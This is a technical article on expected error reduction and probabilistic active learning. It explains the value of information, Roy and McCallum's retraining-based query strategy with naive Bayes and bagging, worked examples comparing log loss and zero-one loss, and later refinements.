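# Expected error reduction and probabilistic active learning: choosing which examples to label by their effect on future error, and the cost of doing so with deep networks

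## Choosing labels as a decision problem

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program chooses which examples people should label. In ordinary supervised learning, people label a set of examples first and the program then fits a model to them. An active learner starts with a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, and requests more labels as it learns, aiming to reach the same accuracy with fewer labels. Labelling can be very slow. Settles (2010) reports in *Active Learning Literature Survey* that transcribing speech sound by sound can take 400 times as long as the recording, or nearly seven hours for one minute of speech.

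Active learning methods differ in how they choose which examples to label. Many use only the current model and choose the examples it classifies with least confidence. Expected error reduction, which dates from 2001, and probabilistic active learning, developed from 2014, instead consider the error the model would still make after learning a candidate's label. Both treat requesting a label as buying information, and statisticians had worked out how to value information by the early 1960s.

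### The loop, and how to measure error

Suppose a program has to sort forum posts into those about baseball and those about hockey. A person labels a few posts, and the program fits a classifier to them. The classifier then estimates the probability that each unlabelled post is about baseball. The unlabelled posts form the pool of candidates for labelling. A query strategy scores each candidate with a formula called an acquisition function and selects the one with the best score. The person labels that post, and the program adds it to the training set and refits the classifier. This repeats until the money runs out or the classifier is accurate enough.

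A loss function puts a number on each mistake. Zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one, so its average is simply the error rate. Log loss applies to classifiers that output probabilities, and equals minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. At a probability of 0.9 the log loss is about 0.11, at 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.30, so confident mistakes are expensive. The risk of a model $f$ is its average loss over the inputs $x$ it will meet and their true labels $y$:

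$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, L(f(x), y)$$

Nobody can compute the risk exactly, because that would take the very labels the learner is trying to do without. A program can, however, compute the loss to expect if its own probabilities were right. For a post with a baseball probability of 0.7, the best guess is "baseball" and the expected zero-one loss is 0.3. In general it is one minus the highest class probability. Under log loss the best forecast is the set of probabilities itself, and its expected loss is the entropy,

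$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

which peaks when all classes are equally likely (0.69 for two classes) and falls to zero at certainty. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, take this as the general definition of uncertainty: the uncertainty in a set of beliefs is the expected loss of the best action given those beliefs. Variance comes out of the same definition when the loss is squared error.

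### Uncertainty sampling

Uncertainty sampling, which goes back to a 1994 paper by Lewis and Gale, requests the label of the candidate about which the current model is most uncertain. With two classes, every measure of uncertainty picks the candidate whose probability is nearest 0.5. With three classes, the measures can pick different candidates. Suppose one candidate has class probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another has 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. Entropy and expected zero-one loss are both higher for the second candidate, so either measure would select it. Margin sampling picks the first because the gap between its top two probabilities is smaller.

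Uncertainty sampling takes little computation and often works. Settles compared it with random selection on the baseball and hockey task, using 2,000 Usenet posts and a logistic regression classifier (a linear model that outputs probabilities). After 30 requested labels, accuracy was 81% with uncertainty sampling and 73% with random selection.

Uncertainty sampling's weakness is that it scores each post in isolation. If the pool contains a single post in Portuguese, with no words in common with the labelled posts, and the classifier gives it a probability of 0.5, uncertainty sampling sends it to the annotator first, even though its label helps classify no other post. Settles illustrates the general case with two candidates, one exactly on the classifier's decision boundary but far from all other examples, and one slightly off the boundary but close to many others. Labelling the second is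 likely to improve the classifier more.

### Error that labels can remove

A probability of 0.5 can also be correct, in which case more labels will not change it. For example, half the posts that say "Great game last night" might be about baseball and half about hockey. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) divides the risk at a single input into the Bayes risk, which is the loss that would remain even for a predictor with access to the true class probabilities, and the regret, which is the extra loss from not having them. If 70% of posts with a certain wording are about baseball and the classifier calls them all hockey, it is wrong 70% of the time. The best possible classifier would call them baseball and be wrong 30% of the time, so the Bayes risk is 30% and the regret is 40 percentage points.

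More labels can reduce the regret but not the Bayes risk. Researchers often call the regret epistemic uncertainty and the Bayes risk aleatoric uncertainty. Entropy combines the two. Bickford Smith and colleagues warn that different papers use these terms for different quantities, and that estimates of how far a model's uncertainty will fall can be badly wrong when the model has little data.

Asking for labels where the learner's regret is highest can work worse than choosing at random. Paplhám and colleagues tested this on image collections in which several people had labelled each picture. They used the spread of those labels as a stand-in for the true class probabilities, which let them compute the current model's regret instead of guessing it. On seven of these datasets they trained networks on one label per image, and choosing by true regret did worse than random choice on six, by up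 to 7.4% in accuracy averaged over the run. True regret beat random choice on a further dataset of faces, where people had guessed ages, but ordinary scores such as entropy generally chose better images to label.

This happens because regret describes the current model at one input, while a new label changes the next model's predictions across all inputs. A rare kind of picture may have a large regret but contribute little to the total error, while labeling a picture the model already handles fairly well may improve its predictions on hundreds of similar ones.

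### What a label is worth

The value of information, a quantity from statistical decision theory, measures this effect. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces its formal study back at least to David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments. Raiffa and Schlaifer developed the concept in a 1961 book as a way to decide whether an experiment is worth running and how large a sample to take. Ronald Howard's paper "Information Value Theory" followed in 1966.

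Parsons and Bao (2018), in *The Value of Information in Retrospect*, set out the definition. Someone must choose an action $a$, and its loss $L(a,\theta)$ depends on an unknown state of the world $\theta$. They can act now, or look at some data $Y$ first. The expected value of sample information is the expected loss of the best action now, minus the expected loss of the best action after seeing the data, averaged over what the data may turn out to be:

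$$\mathrm{EVSI}(Y) = \min_a \mathbb{E}\{L(a,\theta)\} \;-\; \mathbb{E}_Y \left\{ \min_a \mathbb{E}\{L(a,\theta) \mid Y\} \right\}$$

In the second term, the minimum is inside the average because the decision-maker can choose the action after seeing the data. For an ideal decision-maker, the difference is never negative.

Suppose that in the sorting task, ten unlabelled posts come from one thread, so they share a topic, and the probability that the topic is baseball is 0.6. Calling all ten "baseball" gives 4 expected mistakes. An annotator glances at one post and names the topic correctly 80% of the time. With probability 0.56 the answer will be "baseball", which raises the probability of baseball to 0.86 and lowers the expected mistakes to 1.43. With probability 0.44 it will be "hockey", and the program should then switch all ten posts to hockey, with 2.73 expected mistakes. The weighted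 average is 2, so the label reduces the expected mistakes by 2. A perfect annotator's label would reduce them by all 4. Labelling the Portuguese post, which uncertainty sampling ranked higher, would reduce them by at most half a mistake.

An annotator who was right only 55% of the time would add no value here, because baseball would still be the better guess even if they answered "hockey". Under zero-one loss, information has value only if it can change a decision. Under log loss, the same answer would have value because it shifts the probabilities. The decisions need not be predictions. *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* (2022) uses the value of information to choose labels for a classifier that guides maintenance. In that setting, uncertainty about a structure's condition justifies a label only if the possible conditions call for different maintenance.

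### From the value of information to a query strategy

For active learning, the observation is the unknown label $y$ of a candidate $x$, and the decisions are the classifier's predictions on an evaluation set, usually the rest of the pool. Write $D$ for the labelled data so far and $p_D$ for the probabilities from a classifier trained on it. The value of asking about $x$ is then

$$V(x) = \sum_{x'} \min_a \sum_{y'} p_D(y' \mid x')\, L(a,y') \;-\; \sum_y p_D(y \mid x) \sum_{x'} \min_a \sum_{y'} p_{D+(x,y)}(y' \mid x')\, L(a,y')$$

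The first term sums the current classifier's expected loss over every example $x'$ in the evaluation set. The second term repeats the sum for a classifier retrained with $x$ labelled $y$, and weights each possible label by its current probability. The part from the minimum onwards is one minus the top class probability under zero-one loss, and the entropy under log loss. The first term is the same for every candidate, so expected error reduction chooses the candidate with the smallest second term. Rules like this, which score a candidate by the model that would result from training on it, are called look-ahead strategies.

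In principle, this deals with both of the earlier difficulties. A label for the Portuguese post barely alters the second term because it changes no other prediction, and a label for an ambiguous post barely alters it because the probabilities stay the same. But the formula departs from the theory in two ways. It uses the classifier's own probabilities in place of the true ones, both to guess the label and to estimate the remaining error. It also uses ordinary retraining in place of Bayesian updating, which revises beliefs exactly by the rules of probability. Bickford Smith and colleagues note that with exact updating, a score of this kind is the value of sample information in Raiffa and Schlaifer's sense. With other learners, the score is an estimate whose accuracy depends on how well both substitutes perform.

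The formula also evaluates only one label at a time. A project with a budget for a hundred labels should ideally compare every set of a hundred candidates under every combination of possible labels, which Paplhám and colleagues describe as intractable in general. Programs instead choose the single best example, obtain its label, retrain and repeat. This procedure is myopic, meaning it judges each query by its immediate effect, and it will not in general find the best set of a hundred.

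Because $V(x)$ has the units of the loss, one can compare it with the cost of a label. Dimitrakakis and Savu-Krohn (2007), in *Cost-minimising strategies for data labelling*, add a fixed price per label to the expected error, and recommend stopping when no number of additional labels is expected to save more than those labels cost. They point out that most query strategies rank candidates without calculating the expected gain, so they provide no estimate to compare with the price.

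### An exact solution for two regression models

Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan (1996), in *Active Learning with Statistical Models*, found two models for which a program can calculate the average over future answers exactly, without retraining. They studied regression, where the model predicts a number, and used squared error as the loss. Expected squared error has three parts: the noise in the outputs, the squared bias (systematic error from a model that cannot match the true function) and the variance (how much the prediction would change with a different training sample). No query can reduce the noise, and Cohn and colleagues assumed the bias was negligible, so they looked for the query that would leave the smallest expected variance, averaged over reference points drawn from the input distribution.

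One of the models was a mixture of Gaussians, which describes the data as overlapping bell-shaped clouds. The other was locally weighted regression, which fits a line around the input in question and gives nearer training points more weight. One ingredient of the calculation for the second model shows why it needs no retraining. Let the training points around a reference input have total weight $n$, mean output $\mu$ and output variance $\sigma^2$, and let the candidate have weight $h$. The expected output variance after the query is

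$$\frac{n\sigma^2}{n+h} + \frac{nh\left(s^2 + (\hat{y}-\mu)^2\right)}{(n+h)^2},$$

where $\hat{y}$ and $s^2$ are the mean and variance that the model predicts for the candidate's output. The unknown output enters only through its squared distance from $\mu$, and the expected value of that square depends on nothing except $\hat{y}$, $s^2$ and $\mu$. An average over infinitely many possible answers becomes a few multiplications.

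Cohn and colleagues tested both models on a simulated two-joint robot arm, predicting the position of the tip from the joint angles. At each step, the program compared 64 random candidates by their effect on 64 reference points. With a mixture of 60 Gaussians, the mean squared error was consistently a third of the same model's error with random queries. Locally weighted regression also improved significantly, and choosing a query with 100 training points took about 0.3 seconds on a workstation of the time.

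The criterion ignores bias, and Cohn and colleagues acknowledge that this can lead to significant errors when the bias is not small. They also review the same approach for neural networks, where it is much less attractive. For these networks, the variance formula is only an approximation, and computing it means inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight in the network, once for each new example. The network also needs computationally intensive retraining after each label.

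## How expected error reduction works

Cohn and colleagues could avoid retraining because their two regression models had a formula for the average over future answers. Most classifiers have no such formula, so Roy and McCallum (2001), in *Toward Optimal Active Learning Through Sampling Estimation of Error Reduction*, tested each possible label by retraining. For every candidate and every label it might have, their program adds the candidate with that label to the training set, retrains the classifier, estimates the remaining error, and then removes the candidate. Roy and McCallum named the method error-reduction sampling, and later researchers call it expected error reduction.

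*Selective Sampling for Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Lindenbaum and colleagues, 1999) had already proposed a look-ahead algorithm for classifiers that assign an example to the class of the most similar labelled examples. Roy and McCallum regard its objective as equivalent to their own under zero-one loss. They added a procedure that suits any classifier that can learn from one more example with little computation, and a method of making the classifier's probabilities less extreme.

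### The algorithm

Each round begins with a classifier trained on the examples labelled so far. The program then works through these steps:

1. Take a candidate from the pool and give it one of the possible labels.
2. Add the candidate and its provisional label to the training set, and retrain the classifier.
3. Estimate the retrained classifier's loss on the other examples in the pool, using its own probabilities.
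4. Remove the provisional label, and repeat steps 1 to 3 with each of the other possible labels.
5. Average the estimated losses, weighting each label by the probability that the current classifier gives it.
6. Do the same for every other candidate, and ask a person to label the one with the lowest average.

Suppose the current classifier gives a forum post a 0.7 probability of being about baseball. The program trains one classifier with the post labelled "baseball" and another with it labelled "hockey". If the "baseball" version would make an estimated 120 mistakes on the rest of the pool and the "hockey" version 150, the post's score is 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 150 = 129. A post with a score of 125 would be a better choice.

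As before, $p_D$ stands for the current classifier's probabilities and $p_{D+(x,y)}$ for the probabilities after retraining with candidate $x$ labelled $y$. Write $U$ for the pool without the candidate. Under log loss, the program chooses the candidate with the smallest value of

$$\mathrm{EER}_{\log}(x) = \sum_y p_D(y \mid x) \left( -\sum_{x' \in U} \sum_{y'} p_{D+(x,y)}(y' \mid x') \log p_{D+(x,y)}(y' \mid x') \right)$$

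and under zero-one loss, the smallest value of

$$\mathrm{EER}_{0/1}(x) = \sum_y p_D(y \mid x) \sum_{x' \in U} \left( 1 - \max_{y'} p_{D+(x,y)}(y' \mid x') \right)$$

Each is the second term of the earlier formula for the value of a label, written for a particular loss. Roy and McCallum also divide by the size of the pool, which doesn't change the ranking.

*A Benchmark and Comparison of Active Learning for Logistic Regression* (Yang and Loog, 2016) gives both the log-loss formula for expected error reduction and the entropy formula for uncertainty sampling. Uncertainty sampling chooses the candidate with the highest entropy before its label is known, while expected error reduction chooses the candidate whose label is expected to leave the lowest entropy across the rest of the pool.

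### What the score takes for granted

The method estimates the retrained classifier's error from that classifier's own probabilities, so a candidate scores well if its label would make the classifier more confident, whether or not that confidence is justified. Roy and McCallum concede that this may seem counter-intuitive. They say that in practice the method selects a document if labelling it would strongly reinforce the classifier's current predictions about documents it is unsure of. They argue that the most useful labels usually agree with the classifier's existing predictions for most of the pool, though not all of it. That seems reasonable for a classifier that is roughly right, but much less so for one trained on a handful of documents.

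The weights in step 5 also come from the current classifier. Yang and Loog (2017) point out in *Active Learning Using Uncertainty Information* that if the classifier gives a candidate's true label a probability of only 0.1, the benefit of learning that label gets a weight of only 0.1 in the average, and the program may pass over an excellent candidate. Other researchers have avoided these probabilities by scoring each candidate by the best or worst result over its possible labels. As a compromise, Yang and Loog multiply each label's estimated error by its probability and score the candidate by the largest product. On a small synthetic dataset, their version chose many points near the decision boundary, whereas the original chose points that were more spread out.

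Using the pool to estimate future error also assumes that the pool resembles the documents the classifier will later classify. Roy and McCallum use the same documents as candidates and as the evaluation set. Mussmann, Reisler and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning with Expected Error Reduction*, instead estimate error on a small separate set of unlabelled examples, so their program can draw candidates from one source while minimising error on another. For example, a company could choose which posts in a large archive to label by how much each is expected to reduce error on last week's posts.

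If these estimates were perfect, expected error reduction would be the optimal way to choose one last example to label, as Paplhám and colleagues point out in their comparison of uncertainty scores.

### A worked example with 21 documents

Suppose a pool contains 21 documents, each belonging to class A or class B. Twenty of them are so similar that they share one unknown probability of belonging to class A. The other is unlike the rest.

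A beta distribution can describe what the learner believes about each unknown probability. In Beta($a$, $b$), $a$ and $b$ act as counts for class A and class B. The estimated probability of class A is $a/(a+b)$, and each new label adds one to the matching count. Kottke, Herde and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Optimal Probabilistic Active Learning Using a Bayesian Approach*, use the same rule for any number of classes. For each class, they add a small starting count to the number of nearby labels of that class, then divide by the total across all classes. A Dirichlet distribution, the equivalent for several classes, replaces the beta distribution.

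The isolated document has one starting count for each class and no labels, so its distribution is Beta(1, 1) and its estimated probability of class A is 0.5. The cluster has the same starting counts plus two labels for class A and one for class B, so its distribution is Beta(3, 2) and its estimated probability is 0.6. Uncertainty sampling therefore picks the isolated document.

Expected error reduction needs the entropy after each possible answer. The table gives it in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

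| Document labelled | Answer | Chance of this answer | New belief | New probability of A | New entropy per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One from the cluster | A | 0.6 | Beta(4, 2) | 0.667 | 0.6365 |
| One from the cluster | B | 0.4 | Beta(3, 3) | 0.500 | 0.6931 |
| The isolated one | A | 0.5 | Beta(2, 1) | 0.667 | 0.6365 |
| The isolated one | B | 0.5 | Beta(1, 2) | 0.333 | 0.6365 |

Before any new label, the entropy of each document in the cluster is 0.6730. After one is labeled, the expected entropy is 0.6 × 0.6365 + 0.4 × 0.6931 = 0.6592, a drop of 0.0138. An answer of "B" would raise the entropy, but the more likely answer of "A" would lower it enough to outweigh this. Because all twenty documents share the same probability, the total expected drop is 20 × 0.0138, or about 0.277 nats.

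The isolated document starts at 0.6931 and falls by 0.057 to 0.6365, whichever label it receives. This drop is four times that of any single document in the cluster, but labeling the isolated document helps with only that document. Expected error reduction therefore selects a document from the cluster, where the total gain is nearly five times as large. It would still have chosen the cluster if the cluster had contained only five documents.

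Each label from the cluster brings a smaller expected gain than the one before. After seven or eight more, the expected gain from another falls below 0.057, and the isolated document becomes the preferred choice.

These totals count all 21 places, including the candidate's own, because each place stands for future documents of the same kind. Roy and McCallum's version leaves the candidate out. The expected entropy of the other 20 documents would then be 13.22 nats after labeling a document in the cluster and 13.46 after labeling the isolated one, so the choice is the same.

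### Shortcuts for naive Bayes

The arithmetic was easy here because a label changed only one pair of counts. In a real pool, the program has to retrain the classifier for every candidate and possible label, and reclassify the rest of the pool each time. With 1,000 unlabelled documents and two classes, choosing one document takes 2,000 retrained classifiers and about two million predictions. Kottke and colleagues calculate that the computing time needed to score one candidate grows with the size of the pool times the square of the number of classes, even for a simple classifier based on similarity to the labelled examples. For uncertainty sampling, the time grows only with the number of classes.

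Roy and McCallum acknowledge that a naive version would be "hopelessly inefficient". They cut the cost mainly by choosing a classifier that can learn one more example without starting again. Support vector machines, which separate classes with a boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, have efficient methods for this. So does naive Bayes, the classifier in their experiments. (Mussmann and colleagues describe the cost of constant retraining as intractable for deep networks.)

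Naive Bayes classifies a document by multiplying together the probabilities of its words in each class, as though the words were independent of one another once the class is known. It estimates the probability of word $w$ in class $c$ from counts:

$$p(w \mid c) = \frac{1 + n_{w,c}}{|V| + n_c}$$

Here $n_{w,c}$ is the number of times the word appears in labelled documents of that class, $n_c$ is the total number of words in those documents, and $|V|$ is the number of different words in the vocabulary. Adding the 1 keeps words that have not yet appeared in the class from having a probability of zero. To train on one more document, the program only has to increase some of these counts.

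Reclassifying the pool can take almost as little computation, because the program divides out the old word probability, multiplies in the new one, and leaves the rest of the earlier calculation alone. Suppose the vocabulary has 10,205 words and the labelled posts about computer graphics contain 600 words, two of which are "render". The probability of "render" in the graphics class is 3/10,805. The program then provisionally adds to that class a 100-word candidate that contains "render" three times. The probability becomes 6/10,905, which is 1.98 times as high. For any other post in the pool that contains "render" once, the program can multiply the old odds of being about graphics by 1.98. If those odds were even, the probability of graphics rises from 0.5 to about 0.66.

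This update is approximate because Roy and McCallum ignore its effect on words that the candidate lacks. Adding 100 words also increases the total in the denominator, so each of those words becomes about 1% less probable in the graphics class. The change is trivial for one word, but in this example it would multiply the odds by 0.4 for a post with 100 such words. The omission matters less as the labelled text grows, because a single document makes up a smaller part of it.

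The same reasoning lets the program skip some documents. If a document shares no words with the candidate, the shortcut leaves its probabilities unchanged, so the program doesn't need to estimate its error again. An inverted index, which lists the documents containing each word, finds the ones that need updating.

Two kinds of sampling reduce the work further. The program can consider a random subset of the pool as candidates, or shortlist candidates with a faster strategy such as uncertainty sampling, but it may then miss the best document. It can also estimate the error on a subset of the pool, though a smaller subset makes every candidate's score noisier. Roy and McCallum think a few hundred documents are enough for a good estimate.

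They also suggest running the computation while a person reads. Labeling a document typically takes at least 30 seconds, so the program can start with a small set of candidates and add more until the person is ready. They consider people's time valuable enough that saving labels should always take priority over saving computation.

### Why they averaged several classifiers

Naive Bayes treats each word as separate evidence, but words in real documents are not independent. A post that mentions "pixel", for example, is more likely to mention "render" as well. Naive Bayes therefore counts much of the same evidence several times, and its probabilities end up very close to 0 or 1. This matters a great deal for expected error reduction, because the classifier has little entropy left to reduce even when many of its predictions are wrong. The extreme probabilities also distort the weights in step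 5, where one of the possible labels gets almost no weight.

Roy and McCallum dealt with this by bagging, which trains several classifiers on random variations of the same data and averages their probabilities. The program draws each classifier's training sample, or bag, at random from the labelled set, allowing repeats, until the bag is as large as the set. With six labelled documents, each bag leaves out two on average, so the classifiers can differ considerably. Roy and McCallum used three bags and drew new ones for every query. The program adds each provisionally labelled document in turn to all three bags.

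Suppose the three classifiers give a post probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.02 of being about graphics. Each prediction looks almost certain, with an entropy below 0.1 nats. Their average is 0.66, with an entropy of 0.64 nats, which reflects the disagreement much better. When the method uses this average, it can count the benefit of a label that would settle the disagreement.

Bagging uses only a classifier's predictions, so it also works with classifiers that don't output probabilities. But it reveals uncertainty only where the classifiers trained on different bags disagree. If all three make the same mistake with high confidence, averaging their predictions gives the same wrong answer with high confidence.

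### The experiments

Roy and McCallum compared four ways of choosing documents: at random, by uncertainty sampling, by density-weighted query by committee, and by their own method with log loss and three bags. Query by committee trains several classifiers and selects the document on which they disagree most. McCallum and Nigam's 1998 paper, *Employing EM and Pool-Based Active Learning for Text Classification*, introduced the density-weighted version, which also considers how similar a document is to the rest of the pool, to avoid choosing unusual documents. It was a strong baseline because McCallum and Nigam had found that their improvements needed less than two-thirds as many labels as earlier forms of query by committee.

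In the first test, the classifiers had to separate posts from two Usenet discussion groups, one about computer graphics and the other about the X Window System, which displays graphical windows. Roy and McCallum removed the message headers, very common words and words that appeared in fewer than three documents. They divided 2,000 posts equally between training and testing, and started with three labelled posts from each discussion group. In every round, the program sampled 250 candidates from the unlabelled posts but estimated the error on all the posts that remained. With two possible labels and three bags, each query required 1,500 classifier updates. Roy and McCallum averaged the results over ten runs.

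The classifier reached 89.2% accuracy with every training post labelled. Expected error reduction reached 77.2% after 16 queries, while density-weighted query by committee needed 68. Counting the six posts labelled at the start, the two methods used 22 and 74 labels. Roy and McCallum describe 77.2% as 85% of the maximum, though it is nearer 87%. Query by committee remained less accurate for the rest of the 100 queries.

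The choice of documents suggests where the advantage came from. Among its first ten posts, expected error reduction selected an average of 9.8 FAQs, tutorials or how-to guides, while query by committee selected 5.8. Roy and McCallum do not treat this as quantitative evidence, but it fits the way the score works. A guide to a subject shares many words with other posts about it, so its label changes many predictions at once.

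Expected error reduction had a smaller advantage on a harder pair of groups, about PC hardware and Microsoft Windows. The maximum accuracy was 88%, and expected error reduction needed 42 queries to reach 75%, compared with 70 for query by committee. Those figures are from Roy and McCallum's text, while the caption to their graph has 45 and 72. With either set of figures, query by committee needed roughly 1.6 times as many labels. Expected error reduction again favoured lists of frequently asked questions, which made up 7.3 of its first ten choices, compared with 2.6 for query by committee, but this time the lists raised accuracy less.

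The remaining test used job advertisements that McCallum's employer, WhizBang! Labs, had collected from company websites and labelled by hand. Roy and McCallum took 500 advertisements from each of six engineering categories and trained classifiers to tell one category from the other five. They averaged the results of ten trials for each category. Expected error reduction reached 82% accuracy after 5 documents, while random selection and query by committee each needed 36. The maximum accuracy was 86%, and the other strategies eventually caught up.

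The last result is less impressive than it looks. If the test documents had the same proportions as the collection, five-sixths of them fell outside the target category, and a classifier that rejected every advertisement would have been right 83% of the time. Reaching 82% quickly might therefore reflect an early tendency to reject advertisements more than any ability to recognise, say, chemical engineering jobs. The newsgroup tests are better evidence because their classes were the same size.

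The evidence covers only two pairs of newsgroups and one type of classifier, and the fourfold saving comes from the easier pair. The experiments showed that the calculation was practical on the computers of 2001, typically taking less than a second per query. They also showed that the choice of loss can decide whether the method works. Roy and McCallum report in a footnote that the zero-one version performed essentially at random, and that they could not explain why.

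Zero-one loss is nevertheless the default in two Python libraries that implement the method. modAL trains a fresh copy of the classifier for every candidate and label, and estimates the error on the rest of the pool. To save time, it can skip candidates at random, much like Roy and McCallum's sample of 250. scikit-activeml also loops over candidates and classes, with an option to train incrementally if the classifier supports it. Unless the user supplies a separate evaluation set, it estimates the error on all the training data, including the candidate and the examples that already have labels. Both libraries also offer log loss, the version that did well in Roy and McCallum's experiments.

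## Where the error estimate misleads

Expected error reduction uses the retrained classifier's uncertainty to measure its error. *Estimating Optimal Active Learning via Model Retraining Improvement* (Evans, Adams and Anagnostopoulos, 2015) points out that the two can move in opposite directions. For example, learning the label of an extreme outlier could make a classifier more certain but wrong more often. The program also uses the same labelled examples to train the classifier and to estimate the class probabilities, which could bias the estimate. After a few rounds, those examples are no longer a random sample, because the program chose them.

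### Too much confidence from too few labels

In a Parzen window classifier, each labelled example votes for its own class with a weight equal to its similarity to the example being classified. Suppose a forum post has a similarity of 0.01 to the only labelled baseball post and 0.0001 to the only labelled hockey post. It is hardly like either, but the classifier divides 0.01 by 0.0101 and gives baseball a probability of 0.99. If much of the pool consists of posts like this one, the expected error on them will be close to zero, leaving expected error reduction almost nothing to reduce there.

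Chapelle (2005), in *Active Learning for Parzen Window Classifier*, used this classifier to minimise an estimate of the test error directly. Chapelle names the need for accurate probabilities as the main difficulty and regularisation, which here means pulling the estimates away from extremes, as a key ingredient. One remedy was a beta prior, which Kottke and colleagues write as a small constant $\epsilon$ added to each class's total:

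$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{k_{x,y} + \epsilon}{\sum_{y'} \left(k_{x,y'} + \epsilon\right)}$$

Here $k_{x,y}$ is the total similarity of $x$ to the labelled examples of class $y$. The constant $\epsilon$ acts like the starting counts in the example with 21 documents. With $\epsilon = 1$, the remote post's probability of being about baseball drops from 0.99 to 0.50. For a post with totals of 30 for baseball and 10 for hockey, the probability barely changes, from 0.75 to 0.74. The score uses the corrected probabilities both to weight the candidate's possible labels and to estimate the error after retraining.

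The choice of $\epsilon$ matters a lot when few examples are labelled. If a post has one very similar labelled neighbour and no others, its expected error is about 0.33 with $\epsilon = 1$, about 0.08 with $\epsilon = 0.1$, and zero without the prior. The value of a second label nearby therefore depends mostly on $\epsilon$, and there are not yet enough labels to check whether $\epsilon$ was chosen well.

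Guo and Greiner (2007), in *Optimistic Active Learning using Mutual Information*, took a different approach. Their system, MM+M, scores each candidate by its most favourable label. In the form that Yang and Loog give for logistic regression, it selects the candidate with the smallest value of

$$\min_y \left( -\sum_{x' \in U} \sum_{y'} p_{D+(x,y)}(y' \mid x') \log p_{D+(x,y)}(y' \mid x') \right)$$

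The optimistic rule uses the log-loss score but replaces the weighted average over possible labels with the minimum, so the early classifier's prediction for the candidate doesn't affect the score. Suppose one post has a 0.7 probability of being about baseball, and the remaining entropy would be 120 nats if it is and 150 if it isn't. For another post, the probability is 0.1 and the entropies are 100 and 140. The weighted averages are 129 and 136, so expected error reduction picks the first post. The optimistic rule compares the minimums, 120 and 100, and picks the second. That is a good choice if the 0.1 came from poor early training, but a bad one if it is accurate. The annotator's label soon shows which is the case, and MM+M changes its selection rule when the label is unexpected.

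Optimism doesn't correct the estimate of remaining entropy, which still comes from the retrained classifier. It may make overconfidence worse, since the rule counts only the label that would leave the classifier most certain. Another variant in Yang and Loog's comparison adds the log loss on the already labelled examples, so a candidate scores worse if its provisional label pulls the classifier away from known labels. This check is lenient because the classifier has just trained on those same labels.

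### Labels that change no prediction

Zero-one loss can mislead even when every probability is right. In the example with 21 documents, each document in the cluster has a 0.6 probability of belonging to class A, so its expected error is 0.4. An answer of "A" would lower the error to 0.333, and an answer of "B" would raise it to 0.5. The average is 0.6 × 0.333 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the expected gain is zero for each of the twenty documents and for the cluster as a whole. The isolated document's error falls from 0.5 to 0.333 with either answer, a gain of 0.167. The program therefore picks the isolated document, although under log loss the cluster's gain was nearly five times as large.

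Mussmann and colleagues give a short proof of why the gain vanishes. Let $a$ be the class that the classifier now predicts for an evaluation example $x'$, and suppose that $a$ stays the best prediction whichever label $y$ the candidate $x$ turns out to have. Write $p(a \mid x', y)$ for the probability of $a$ after learning that label. The expected error is then

$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\left(1 - p(a \mid x', y)\right) = 1 - \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, p(a \mid x', y) = 1 - p(a \mid x'),$$

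which is the same as before the label. The last step is the law of total probability: the updated probabilities, averaged over the possible answers, give back the current one. In the cluster, 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6.

A candidate scores above zero only if at least one of its possible labels would reverse a prediction, which happens mainly near the decision boundary. A label that could make the classifier much surer about hundreds of documents adds nothing to the candidate's score if it reverses none of the predictions for them.

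This probably explains why Roy and McCallum got essentially random results with zero-one loss. Naive Bayes gives such extreme probabilities that one more document seldom reverses a prediction. Their updates didn't follow the law of total probability exactly, so the scores would have been small and erratic instead of exactly zero, and choosing the largest would have been much like choosing at random.

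Mussmann and colleagues saw the same weakness with neural networks in some tests. They compared average accuracy over the labelling run on several image collections, using 100 evaluation images to estimate each candidate's effect. The table shows three of the tests in which the starting images and the pool came from the same source.

| Images | Random selection | Zero-one loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
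| Tissue samples, with or without cancer | 97.0% | 97.1% | 98.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 96.2% | 96.7% | 97.5% |
| Wildlife camera photographs | 88.0% | 92.2% | 92.5% |

The zero-one version was far better than random selection on the wildlife photographs, and nearly as good as the log-loss version, but it gained almost nothing on the tissue samples. The log-loss version ended with higher accuracy in all three tests, even though the zero-one version was designed to lower the error rate directly.

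### Smoothing the objective

Zhao, Dougherty and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Aware Active Learning for Optimal Bayesian Classifier*, describe a strategy as stuck when every candidate scores zero, so that the choice becomes random, although the classifier could still improve. They measure the room for improvement with the mean objective cost of uncertainty, which is the extra error to expect from not knowing the true model. At one evaluation example it is

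$$K(x') = \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\max_y p(y \mid x', \theta)\right] - \max_y p(y \mid x'),$$

where $\theta$ is a possible model and the average runs over the learner's current beliefs. Someone who knew the true share of class A in the cluster would always predict the majority class. Averaged over the learner's Beta(3, 2) beliefs, that person would be wrong 31.25% of the time, compared with 40% for the learner. The cost $K$ is therefore 0.0875 per document, or 1.75 mistakes across the cluster. More labels could remove most of those mistakes, yet the next one scores zero.

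Choosing the candidate with the largest expected fall in this cost is the same as expected error reduction under zero-one loss, because the error of the person who knows the truth cancels out. Plotted against the learner's beliefs, the cost consists of straight pieces, and along each piece the predictions stay the same. If every possible answer keeps the beliefs on one piece, the average cost after the answer equals the cost before it. Zhao and colleagues bend the pieces by giving each example a weight:

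$$M_w = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\left(1 - c\,K(x')\right) K(x')\right], \qquad 0 < c \le 1$$

In the cluster, $K$ would fall to 0.0417 after "A" and rise to 0.1563 after "B", for an average of 0.0875, its current value. With $c = 1$, the weighted cost falls from 0.0798 to an average of 0.0767, a gain of 0.0032 per document and 0.063 for the cluster. The isolated document still ranks first, with a weighted gain of 0.111, but once it is labeled the cluster still has a positive score, whereas under the original objective every remaining candidate would score zero.

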